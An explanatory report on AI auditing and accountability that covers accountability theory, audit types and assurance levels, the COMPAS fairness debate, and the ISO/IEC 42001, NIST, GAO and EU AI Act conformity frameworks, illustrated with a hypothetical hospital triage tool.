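# Auditing and accountability frameworks for AI systems

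## What an AI audit is and how it makes anyone accountable

An AI audit is a structured check of whether an AI system, and the organisation behind it, meet stated requirements. The auditor must be someone who is not responsible for the system. The idea comes from financial auditing, where an accountant examines a company's books for investors and lenders who cannot examine them themselves. Auditors now do comparable work on systems that rank job applicants or sort patients, and on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The developer is the organisation that builds a system, the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work (such as a hospital or an employer), and the auditee is whichever of the two the auditor examines.

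### Accountability as a relation

Governments and companies usually justify audits as a means to accountability, a word vague enough to cover almost anything good. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European officials, whose forums are parliaments, courts and audit offices, but the definition also applies easily to companies.

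The last element, the possibility of consequences, matters most for audits. For Bovens, it separates accountability from volunteering information, even if no one imposes the consequences. Publishing documents is not enough, because no particular body has to read them and ask questions. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they can come from somewhere other than the forum. For example, an ombudsman or a national audit office can expose mismanagement but usually cannot order a remedy. Instead, parliament puts pressure on a minister, who puts pressure on the agency.

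Most AI auditors, like the audit office, can question a developer and report that its product falls short, but they cannot fine the developer or take the product off the market. An audit makes a developer accountable only if its conclusion reaches someone who can impose consequences, such as a regulator, a court or a customer ready to cancel the contract. Bovens counts voluntary audits as a self-imposed form of the duty to explain. That seems right, but a company that commissions an audit, picks the questions and may keep the answers to itself meets very little of the definition of accountability.

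### The parts of an audit

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to sort emergency patients. The tool reads vital signs and the nurse's notes and assigns each patient one of five levels of urgency. An audit of this tool has the same parts as any other audit, and accountants have the most developed vocabulary for them. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international accounting standard for checks on anything other than past financial statements, distinguishes the practitioner, who does the checking, from the responsible party (here the developer) and the intended users (perhaps the hospital's board and a health regulator), who will rely on the result. An engaging party commissions the work, though in financial auditing the auditee normally pays for it.

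The auditor judges the tool against criteria. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) draw on their experience of auditing hiring tools to argue that criteria should let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence the auditor can obtain. "The tool puts at least 95 percent of patients who later need intensive care in the two most urgent levels, in every age group" meets that standard, while "The tool is safe" does not.

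The accounting standard treats the quantity and quality of evidence separately. Ten thousand patient records from a different hospital, for example, are plentiful evidence of doubtful relevance. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, adds a distinction between findings and conclusions. A finding is the result of comparing evidence with the criteria. The conclusion is the overall outcome after the auditor has weighed all the findings against the purpose of the audit, so a report can contain several bad findings and still reach a favourable conclusion.

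Lam and colleagues describe a direct approach to auditing, in which the auditor tests the system, and an indirect one, in which the auditee tests it and the auditor examines the evidence and the quality of the procedures. Direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping, but Lam and colleagues prefer the indirect approach, partly because it is cheaper when the auditee has a competent internal team and partly because auditors who run their own tests end up evaluating their own work.

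### Evaluations, impact assessments and certificates

People use "audit" for several related activities. If engineers run the triage tool on last year's patients and report that it caught 93 percent of heart attacks, they have evaluated it. An auditor may use that figure as evidence, but someone still has to decide whether 93 percent is enough. For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 audit practitioners and found many software tools for evaluating systems but few that help to hold anyone accountable.

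In an impact assessment, the hospital would ask whom the tool might harm and how, before using it with any patient. For instance, a nurse may take less detailed notes when a patient speaks little English. Lam and colleagues point out that an impact assessment has an open-ended output, typically a ranked list of risks, whereas an audit must end in a determination that others can act on. In its summary of the terms, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reserves "algorithmic impact evaluation" for a study of the effects after launch.

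A successful audit may lead to certification, in which an outside body issues a certificate that the auditee meets a standard. Often the standard covers a management system, meaning the way an organisation runs its processes. For a hospital, such a certificate is not a guarantee that the triage tool is accurate.

A conformity assessment is the procedure that shows, before sale or use, that a product meets legal requirements. The EU's AI Act requires one for systems it classes as high-risk. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain that an independent organisation, called a "notified body", performs the assessment in certain cases. Some scholars count the whole procedure as auditing, but the term fits poorly when the developer performs the assessment alone.

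### Who audits, and how much confidence the result carries

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, the organisation checks itself or has someone do so on its behalf, as when the triage developer's quality team reviews the tool. In a second-party audit, a customer or another interested party checks the organisation, as when the hospital sends its own staff to examine the developer. In a third-party audit, an independent body, such as a certification company or a government agency, does the checking.

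Not all writers on AI follow ISO's scheme. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses "second-party" for contractors the developer pays, including the large consulting firms, and "third-party" only for organisations that have no contract with the developer. A certification company that the developer pays is therefore a third party under ISO's guidelines but a second party under the paper's definitions. Lam and colleagues count a paid auditor as independent if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. So a reader told only that a system passed a third-party audit cannot tell who paid for the audit.

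Auditors also state how confident they are in their conclusions, and the IAASB recognises two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion that the developer's statement about the triage tool is correct in all important respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything they found suggests the statement is materially wrong. The label matters because "we found nothing wrong" after a week with the paperwork can sound as reassuring as an opinion after months of testing. Neither level amounts to certainty, because auditors have finite time and work from samples.

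### Process and outcomes

An auditor can examine how an organisation works or what its system does. A process audit of the triage developer would cover who approves new versions, how staff record complaints and whether anyone checked the training data. An outcome audit would run the tool on patient records and compare its rankings with what later happened to the patients.

A developer can follow every written procedure and still ship a triage tool that underrates heart attacks in women, because no procedure required checking for that error. An outcome audit might catch it, but the audit covers only one version of the tool on one set of patients. It reveals little about why the tool fails, whether the next version will fail too, or how nurses use the tool's rankings.

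Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, therefore combine the two, on the ground that each gives an incomplete signal. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool in a private company and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency, and interviewed six experts, which is encouraging but early evidence. They also take it as a premise, without testing it, that the way an organisation builds a system shapes how the system later behaves. Much of the value of process audits rests on that premise. (Kim and colleagues call the combined exercise "assurance" and keep "audit" for after-the-fact checks of outcomes. ISO and the accountants use the words differently.)

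### From outside tests to legal duties

Much of the early work came from outsiders who tested systems already in use. In May 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters made a public records request to the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, and received the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. They kept the pretrial cases and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth.

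Two years of follow-up data were available for 7,214 defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had scored 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had scored 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

Critics of the analysis replied that the proper test was calibration, meaning that a given score should imply the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race, and that COMPAS passed it. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) showed that both sides could be right about the numbers. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, PPV the share of people with higher scores who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders with low scores, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders with higher scores. Then

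FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different values of p, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match unless prediction is perfect. In ProPublica's tables, PPV was close (63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants), while p was 51 percent and 39 percent. Putting ProPublica's figures into the formula for the false positive rate gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or about 0.45, for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or about 0.23, for white defendants, which is the gap ProPublica reported.

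The two sides had judged COMPAS against different criteria, and nobody had decided beforehand which ones applied. More data would not have settled that question, because fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", as *Fair prediction with disparate impact* puts it.

Outside tests like this come after a system has already affected people, and the testers normally see only its outputs. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, most of them then at Google, proposed an audit that a developer's own staff would run before launch. It has five stages:

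1. Scoping. The auditors compare the intended use with the organisation's declared principles and write a social impact assessment.
2. Mapping. They chart who built which part, interview those people, and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing the ways a design could fail and what would follow.
3. Artifact collection. They gather the documents that should exist, such as datasheets on the training data and "model cards" on performance and intended use, and have missing ones written.
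4. Testing. They try to provoke the failures that the analysis ranked highest.
5. Reflection. They set the results against the principles and agree a plan of repair with the engineers, or advise against launching.

The documents go into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that a later reader can reconstruct the key decisions. Raji and colleagues applied the procedure to two imaginary projects. A photo booth that takes a picture when people smile might need more varied training faces and an opt-in screen, while a tool for screening child abuse reports might have to be cancelled. Imaginary cases can show what a thorough internal audit would contain, but not how a real company would react to an unwelcome result. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors, who in Bovens's terms are a forum inside the actor, share an interest with the people they audit.

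Voluntary frameworks such as the US government's NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 gave organisations a fuller set of practices, mainly to apply to themselves. Lawmakers had already begun to make some audits compulsory. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes how the EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, at a reasonable level of assurance. Illinois now has an audit law for the developers of the most capable models. Lam and colleagues complain that such laws mostly leave auditors to work out how to perform the audit.

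### The case for a common framework, and against it

That gap is the main reason for wanting a common framework. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) argue in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that without accepted standards, outsiders can hardly verify a claim that a product "has been audited", and the claim may do harm by making a bad system seem trustworthy. Kim and colleagues add that a standard method would let people compare systems and would spare organisations from designing their own assessments, which many cannot afford to do. A standard method may also make companies more likely to respect an audit's result. Raji and colleagues cite international surveys of tax compliance in which a fixed and vetted method was among the most effective ways to achieve this.

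The main objection is that AI systems differ too much for one checklist. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, holds that assessors need several approaches to cover the range of products, and that their needs will change as the technology does. A standard bias test of the triage tool would compare error rates by sex and ethnic group. It would miss a tendency to underrate patients who arrive unable to speak, or a habit among nurses of no longer rechecking people in the waiting room once the tool has ranked them low.

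Some evidence suggests that attention does narrow in this way. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, an interview study of 34 people in seven countries, found that audits focus on bias, privacy and explainability to the exclusion of other principles, and links this pattern to regulation. Raji and colleagues recommend checklists but warn against applying them blindly. They prefer questions that make engineers describe what they did over yes-or-no questions.

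A partial solution is to standardise the audit procedure but let the tests vary. IAASB defines evidence and the two levels of assurance, and lets the criteria vary with the subject. Raji and colleagues fix five stages and expect the tests to change with the setting. This makes results hard to compare. Two hospitals could each have a sound audit of a triage tool and still not know whose tool is safer, because the auditors tested for different things.

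## Choosing the standards to audit against

An auditor of the hospital's triage tool would usually do better to start from a published set of criteria than to write new ones, because nobody outside the hospital would know how demanding the new ones were. The main published sets are the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, a framework from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), and the European standards that support the EU's AI Act. An organisation following any of them has to find out how its AI systems might cause harm and do something about it. The sets differ a good deal in how much the organisation can decide for itself and in what a favourable result is worth.

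### ISO/IEC 42001 and the statement of applicability

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, published in December 2023, for organisations that develop or use AI. Its main clauses follow the same cycle as ISO's other management standards. The organisation works out whom its AI work affects and which parts of the business the management system will cover (clause 4). Senior managers adopt a policy and assign responsibilities (clause 5). Staff assess the risks and plan how to treat them (clause 6), and the organisation provides the people, skills and records they need (clause 7). Staff then carry out the plan, reassess the risks and assess the effects on people (clause 8). The organisation checks whether the management system is working (clause 9) and corrects what isn't (clause 10). No clause sets a maximum error rate for a triage tool or any other AI system.

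Annex A of the standard adds 38 controls, specific measures for dealing with risks. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* sorts them into nine areas. Three cover the organisation's AI policies, responsibilities and resources. The other six cover impact assessment, system development, data governance, transparency, responsible use of AI and third-party relationships.

An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. Under clause 6.1.3, it writes a statement of applicability that lists every control, whether it applies and the reason for including or excluding it. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, a guide from a compliance software company, notes that a control may be critical for a lender that scores credit applications and irrelevant to a team that uses AI only to search its own documents. If an organisation excludes a control without a credible reason, the auditor records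 a finding. A triage developer that writes all its own software might reasonably exclude a control on suppliers, but the auditor should reject that exclusion if the developer licenses another company's language model to read the nurse's notes.

The statement also records how far the company has implemented each control. A template from the software company Aona AI, *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability Template*, includes a sample entry for logging in which a customer chatbot already keeps logs and two internal assistants will start later. The template marks the entry "in progress", and Aona AI says auditors do not treat this as a failure if the plan is credible. So two companies with the same certificate may have quite different controls in operation. Customers who want to know what a certificate covers should also ask for the statement. Some companies, including the German software firm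 SAP, publish theirs.

For certification, an outside body samples evidence that the management system has been operating as described. That body issues the certificate, not ISO. (A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifying bodies, and surveillance audits follow the first certificate.)

### Two American frameworks

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary and not specific to any sector. It begins with the characteristics of a trustworthy system, which include validity, safety, security, transparency, privacy and the management of harmful bias. Its core then divides the work into four functions:

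- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and oversight across the whole organisation.
- Map covers the setting of a particular system, including its purpose and the people it might affect.
- Measure covers testing the system and tracking the risks that Map identified.
- Manage covers deciding which risks to treat first, treating them, and responding when something goes wrong.

Each function breaks down into categories and subcategories, which NIST words as outcomes. Under Govern 1.3, for instance, an organisation should have a process for deciding how much risk management it needs, given its own risk tolerance. An auditor can check that such a process exists, but the subcategory does not determine whether the tolerance is sensible for emergency medicine. Anyone auditing against the NIST framework therefore first has to turn its outcomes into criteria and define what counts as a pass.

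NIST was revising the framework in 2026. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. It is not clear how much this will change the material on harmful bias. An audit report that cites "the NIST framework" without a version number may soon be ambiguous on the points that matter to people the system treats unfairly.

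GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an AI framework in 2021 with auditors in mind. Nixon Peabody, a law firm, quotes its four principles in a summary, *The Government Accountability Office’s framework for AI use in the government* (2021). Governance covers the processes for managing and overseeing a system, and data covers the quality, reliability and representativeness of what goes into it. Performance means producing "results that are consistent with program objectives", and monitoring means ensuring the system stays reliable and relevant over time.

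Under each principle, GAO lists key practices, with questions for managers and auditors and procedures for the auditor to carry out. This is closer to a working audit programme than anything in the NIST core. Under the performance principle, the auditor also has to look beyond the paperwork. If the hospital bought the triage tool so that the sickest patients would see a doctor sooner, the auditor has to ask whether they do. A tool that ranks patients accurately could still fail if the nurses ignore it.

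GAO based its framework on a forum of experts from government, industry and nonprofits, and on interviews with inspectors general. According to the news site MeriTalk, it included a practice only if at least two sources had noted its importance. This is evidence that specialists agree on the practices, but it does not show that agencies following them have fewer failures.

### The European harmonised standards

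The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems as results to achieve and leaves the technical solution open. The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. If a developer follows one, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity gives the European standards a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 and the American frameworks lack. It begins when the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, not when the standards bodies publish it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law before citing it.

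CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public draft of the standard on quality management, also allows developers to show compliance through specifications the Commission has adopted, through other standards, or through a solution of their own. It gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and develops its own technical approach from an in-depth risk assessment. Such a company gets no presumption of conformity and has to make the whole case for compliance itself.

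The main standards divide up the Act as follows.

| Standard | Subject | Articles of the AI Act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management system | 17 and 72, and part of 11 | Published July 2026, in the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 | Quality of datasets, and management of bias | 10 | Under development in July 2026 |
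| prEN 18229, in several parts | Logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness | 12 to 15 | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Under development in July 2026 |

Work on the standards has run late. A presentation at the Council of the EU shows that the Commission first set a deadline of April 2025 and then moved it to August 2026. In July 2026 a Luxembourg government data sheet, *AI ACT and Standardization*, listed 18 publications from the committee responsible, but EN 18286 was the only main standard among them. The others included technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists. EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the Act to be cited in the Official Journal, on 14 October 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

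The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which may differ from the final text, gives a presumption of conformity only for the duties to have a quality management system and to monitor a product after sale, and for one sentence on technical documentation. The part on risk management counts only if the developer also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9, and the standard for such systems was still under development in July. The presumption does not cover the triage tool's accuracy.

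The draft also defines "quality" as compliance with the AI Act, whereas the definition in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, includes what customers expect. A developer could therefore satisfy all its customers and still fail under EN 18286.

The way these standards are made has caused some unease. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the formal vote if it had a positive result in public consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary, and says that the next version will address comments on such a draft. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more openness in the process (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The concern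 seems justified, because a text with legal effect deserves more scrutiny than an ordinary industry guideline.

### One requirement in four versions

Under all the frameworks, an organisation should monitor a system after release. The requirement and the evidence for the triage tool might look like this.

| Framework | What it expects | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Define what the system needs in operation, including performance monitoring, repairs and updates (an Annex A control); reassess risks and effects on people | The statement of applicability, the monitoring procedure, logs, and the latest risk assessment |
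| NIST | Plan "ongoing monitoring and periodic review" of risk management, with roles and a frequency (Govern 1.5); carry out a monitoring plan for the released system (Manage 4.1) | The plan, the name of the person responsible, records of reviews on the planned dates, and feedback from nurses |
| GAO | Plan the monitoring, set limits on how far data and results may drift, and document the results and any corrections | The limits and the reasons for them, results over time, and a decision on whether the tool still serves its purpose |
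| EN 18286 (draft) | Run a documented monitoring system from release until the tool is no longer in use, and define what counts as a breach | The items above, plus complaints, instructions to the hospital, and the record of each breach and its correction |

In the NIST row, Govern 1.5 covers monitoring of the risk management process, not the tool. A developer could meet Govern 1.5 by reviewing its process every quarter, with full minutes, and never look at how the tool ranked a patient. Manage 4.1 covers monitoring of the tool itself, but this helps only if the auditor has included it in the criteria.

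The European draft is the most detailed. It requires the developer to gather information from hospitals, logs, regulators and complaints, and to use feedback from the people affected. If the developer needs the hospital's help to monitor the tool, the instructions for use must specify what the hospital should monitor where this is necessary to reduce risk. This matters for triage, since only the hospital knows which patients later went to intensive care. The draft also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, including a maximum of ten days after a death.

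Suppose the developer has committed to the earlier criterion, which requires the tool to put at least 95 percent of patients who later need intensive care in the two most urgent levels, in every age group. In March, the tool did this for 194 of 200 such patients, or 97 percent. But among the 60 who were over 75, it did so for only 54, or 90 percent. A monthly report that gave only the overall figure would not show that the tool had missed the criterion for patients over 75.

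It might also be bad luck, since a tool that does catch 95 percent of these older patients would still miss six or more out of 60 in about 8 percent of months. The developer therefore needs to decide in advance whether a breach means one bad month, three in a row or a steady decline. The draft tells developers to define this, and the possibilities it lists are single events, collections of events over a period, shifts over time and tolerance ranges.

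A monitoring plan shows only what the developer meant to do, so it would not satisfy a careful auditor on its own. Better evidence is a breach the auditor can follow from beginning to end: the date of the bad result, who noticed it, what they decided, how the tool was changed and the figures afterwards. If the file shows no breaches in two years, the auditor should recalculate a few months of figures from the logs, because the tool may have worked perfectly or nobody may have checked it.

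### What a crosswalk can and cannot do

Much of this evidence can be used for more than one framework. A crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework with those of another, helps organisations avoid assembling the same evidence repeatedly. NIST publishes one for its own framework and ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it matches Govern 1.5 with the ISO clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. A company with an ISO certificate can use the table to find existing documents that support NIST outcomes, and to identify outcomes for which it has none.

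Items that share a row in the table can still have different requirements. Under Govern 1.5, the organisation should decide how often it will review its risk management. A company might produce an excellent risk assessment under the ISO clauses but have no date for the next review. An auditor who accepted the ISO evidence because of the shared row would miss this.

Some crosswalks are more exact. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* compares a large catalogue of security controls with ISO/IEC 42001. It labels each pair as equal, subset, superset, intersecting or unrelated, and records how strong the match is. If requirement A is a subset of requirement B, an organisation that meets B has met A, but one that meets A may still fail B. If the two only intersect, meeting one doesn't show that an organisation meets all of the other. Choosing a label still takes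 judgement, and two specialists may disagree.

Blank cells in a comparison table can also mislead readers into thinking that a standard does not cover a subject. The European draft includes a table of its clauses beside those of ISO/IEC 42001, which compares only chapter headings and a few of the clauses below them. The table shows no counterpart for the draft's chapter on operation, which contains the monitoring and incident duties. But according to a note in that chapter, the text on documenting failures is identical to a clause of ISO/IEC 42001, and the text on correcting them is adapted from it.

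Crosswalks also go out of date. NIST based its table on the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, and the NIST half will need updating once the revised framework appears. And no crosswalk can transfer legal effect. Even if a company's ISO documents matched EN 18286 word for word, the company would still have to show that it met the standard the Commission has cited to gain the presumption of conformity.

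### The criticism that certificates cover only process

An organisation certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can still ship a harmful product, which is the usual complaint about management system standards. Even Nexurion's compliance guide, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, states that the certificate covers the management system and not a model or a product.

The organisation sets its own objectives and decides how much risk it will accept. If the triage developer's managers approve a target of 80 percent instead of 95, the auditor can check that they had the authority to approve it, that they wrote down their reasons and that the tool reached 80. All three checks can pass while one in five patients who need intensive care waits too long. The organisation also draws the boundary of the system and can leave out controls if it has a reason, so a determined company could probably get a certificate that gives very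 little information about its riskiest product.

Defenders can reply that a product test goes out of date. NIST points out that the data behind AI systems can change over time, sometimes significantly and unexpectedly. If the hospital starts admitting a different mix of patients, last year's test will not catch the problem, but a working process for monitoring and correction might. A management system also leaves records, so after a death an investigator can find out who accepted the 80 percent target and what they knew.

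A process standard can also require evidence about outcomes. The European draft requires a developer to write test plans with numerical limits or other verifiable acceptance criteria suited to the tool's purpose, and to keep the results. Because the draft defines quality as compliance with the law, a regulator can disagree if the developer's managers decide that 80 percent is good enough. This is an improvement on ISO/IEC 42001, although neither document sets the limits.

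The reply justifies having management systems, but it does not show that the certificate is evidence that a particular product is safe, and companies that advertise it that way deserve the criticism. How much the certificate should raise a customer's confidence depends on whether better-run organisations build better systems, an untested premise that Kim and colleagues' method also relies on. By late 2026, Europe had also finished its standard for the process before those for data, accuracy and human oversight, so its system has some of the same weakness for now.

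### Which to choose

The choice depends mainly on who will rely on the audit result. A developer that wants to sell a high-risk system in the EU has good reason to start with EN 18286 and follow the drafts of the other standards, because these standards will shape the legal procedure for showing conformity. It should not expect an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to replace them. ISO/IEC 42001 is the natural choice when the audience is business customers in several countries who want a certificate they recognise.

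An organisation that is new to AI auditing and mainly wants to improve its own practices can start with the NIST framework. It is free to read, whereas the ISO and European standards cost money, and the work will carry over to a later certification. GAO's questions and procedures are the most immediately useful for a government auditor, and they would also suit a private hospital.

None of these choices gives the triage auditor a pass mark. Before the audit begins, the hospital, the developer and preferably some emergency doctors have to agree on one, the groups of patients it applies to and the period over which to measure performance. The auditor can then judge the process against a framework and the tool against a page or two of these criteria. If the budget covers only one, a hospital about to use the tool with patients should probably pay for the test of the tool.

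## Checking a high-risk system under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to follow a fixed procedure before selling it or putting it into use in the EU. The developer decides whether the system is high-risk, builds it to the Act's requirements, assesses it or has an outside body do so, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers it in an EU database. None of this is compulsory yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

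Two imaginary products will show how the procedure works. One is a tool that reads job applicants' CVs and ranks them for an employer. The other is a camera system that compares faces in a stadium crowd with a list of banned fans. The camera system's developer has applied only some of the harmonised standards.

### Is the system high-risk?

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. To be high-risk, the AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the law on that product must require a third-party conformity assessment. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so AI that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

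Article 6(2) covers particular uses of AI, which Annex III lists under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The CV tool comes under employment and the stadium system under biometrics. An airport gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo does not come under biometrics, because Annex III excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity. The stadium developer also has to check that the use is legal, since Annex III does not authorise anything that other laws forbid.

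A system in one of these areas can still be exempt under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The Commission published draft guidelines on this exemption for consultation on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). In the Commission's hiring examples, software that organises information from CVs into a searchable database is exempt, while software that scores or ranks applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter can overrule it. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* warns employers that putting a human in the loop does not by itself change the classification. A system that profiles people can never be exempt, which rules out almost any tool that scores applicants on their personal characteristics.

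An exempt system can easily become high-risk. If the exempt database later gains a button that shortlists the best matches, it starts to resemble the sourcing tool that the Commission classes as high-risk in another example.

The developer makes this decision alone. It must write down its reasons before launch, show them to an authority on request, and register the exempt system. The Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement, but negotiators rejected the proposal, as the law firm Freshfields explains. However, the Digital Omnibus removed the summary of the developer's reasons from the register entry, so the public can see which exemption a developer claims but not why it thinks the exemption applies.

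An employer can also become the developer, or "provider", without meaning to. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, defines "provider" to include anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name. Under Article 25, a company that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs also takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's maker then has to supply documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

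### What the developer has to build

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system. For the two products they might mean the following.

| Requirement | CV-ranking tool | Stadium system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Look for unfair effects, such as low rankings for people with career breaks, and reduce them | Estimate how often the system will flag an innocent fan, and for which groups |
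| Data (Article 10) | Use CVs typical of the applicants the tool will meet, not only those of past hires | Use faces of all ages and skin tones, at stadium distances and in stadium light |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe the design, data and tests in enough detail for an authority to judge compliance | The same, for the notified body as well |
| Logging (Article 12) | Record events that help someone trace a bad ranking | Record each period of use, the list searched, the images that produced a match and who verified it |
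| Instructions (Article 13) | Tell the employer what the tool is for and where it performs badly | Tell the stadium what error rates to expect |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let a recruiter understand and override a ranking | Have two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Resist applicants who hide instructions to the AI in their CVs | Resist attempts to fool the cameras |

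Testing is part of risk management. The developer has to set metrics and thresholds in advance and test the system against them before launch. The Act does not specify the thresholds.

To find out whether the CV tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the developer may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally forbids it to process. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added, allows this under six conditions. For example, the developer may use ethnicity data only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and must delete the ethnicity data once it has corrected the bias. Other parties also cannot have access to the data, which protects applicants but could make it hard for an outside auditor to repeat the test.

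The developer also needs a quality management system under Article 17, with written procedures for design, testing, data, complaints and monitoring after sale. Smaller companies can meet parts of this requirement in a simplified way. They can also provide the technical documentation on a shorter form, which notified bodies must accept.

The employer or the stadium still has some responsibility after buying a compliant tool. Deployers have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep its logs. Public bodies and some private deployers also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

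### The two assessment routes

For the CV tool, the assessment is internal control, under Annex VI. The developer makes three checks:

1. that its quality management system complies with Article 17;
2. that the system meets the requirements in the table, judging from the technical documentation;
3. that the design process and the plans for monitoring after sale match that documentation.

Nobody outside the company takes part. The Act prescribes this route for seven of the eight headings in Annex III, all except biometrics. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers under those headings "must follow" it. A cautious developer of a CV tool therefore cannot opt for a notified body's assessment under the Act, though it can still hire an auditor privately. The lack of harmonised standards does not change the route.

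Biometric systems come under Article 43(1). If the developer has applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt as a substitute, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. It has to use a notified body if:

- there are no harmonised standards and no common specifications;
- it has applied none of the relevant standard, or only part of it;
- common specifications fill the gap but it has not applied them;
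- the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

The stadium developer applied only part of the standards, so it has to go to a notified body. Even a more diligent competitor would have had trouble avoiding one in late 2026, because most of the standards were still missing.

Under Annex VII, the developer applies to a notified body of its choice, which checks the developer's quality management system against Article 17 and examines the technical documentation of the particular system. When examining the documentation, the body can see the training and test data where relevant, and it can require more evidence or further tests. If the developer's tests do not satisfy the body, it runs its own. It gets access to the trained model only after other reasonable means of checking have failed. In Lam and colleagues'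 terms, this is an indirect audit that can become a direct one.

If the stadium system passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years and then periodically audits the quality management system. If the AI system fails because of its training data, the developer must retrain it before applying again.

If the customer for a biometric system were the police or an immigration authority, the market surveillance authority, which normally supervises products already on sale, would act as the notified body. If the developer had built the system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office might be responsible for the assessment. The Commission would then delegate the work to a notified body, and the developer would pay for it.

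Products in Annex I follow the procedure in their own safety law, with the AI requirements added. A notified body is not always necessary here either. If a product law lets manufacturers rely on harmonised standards instead, they can still do so, as long as they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. A system on both lists follows the product law. The hospital's triage tool is probably on both, since Annex III mentions emergency triage and the tool is likely to be a medical device.

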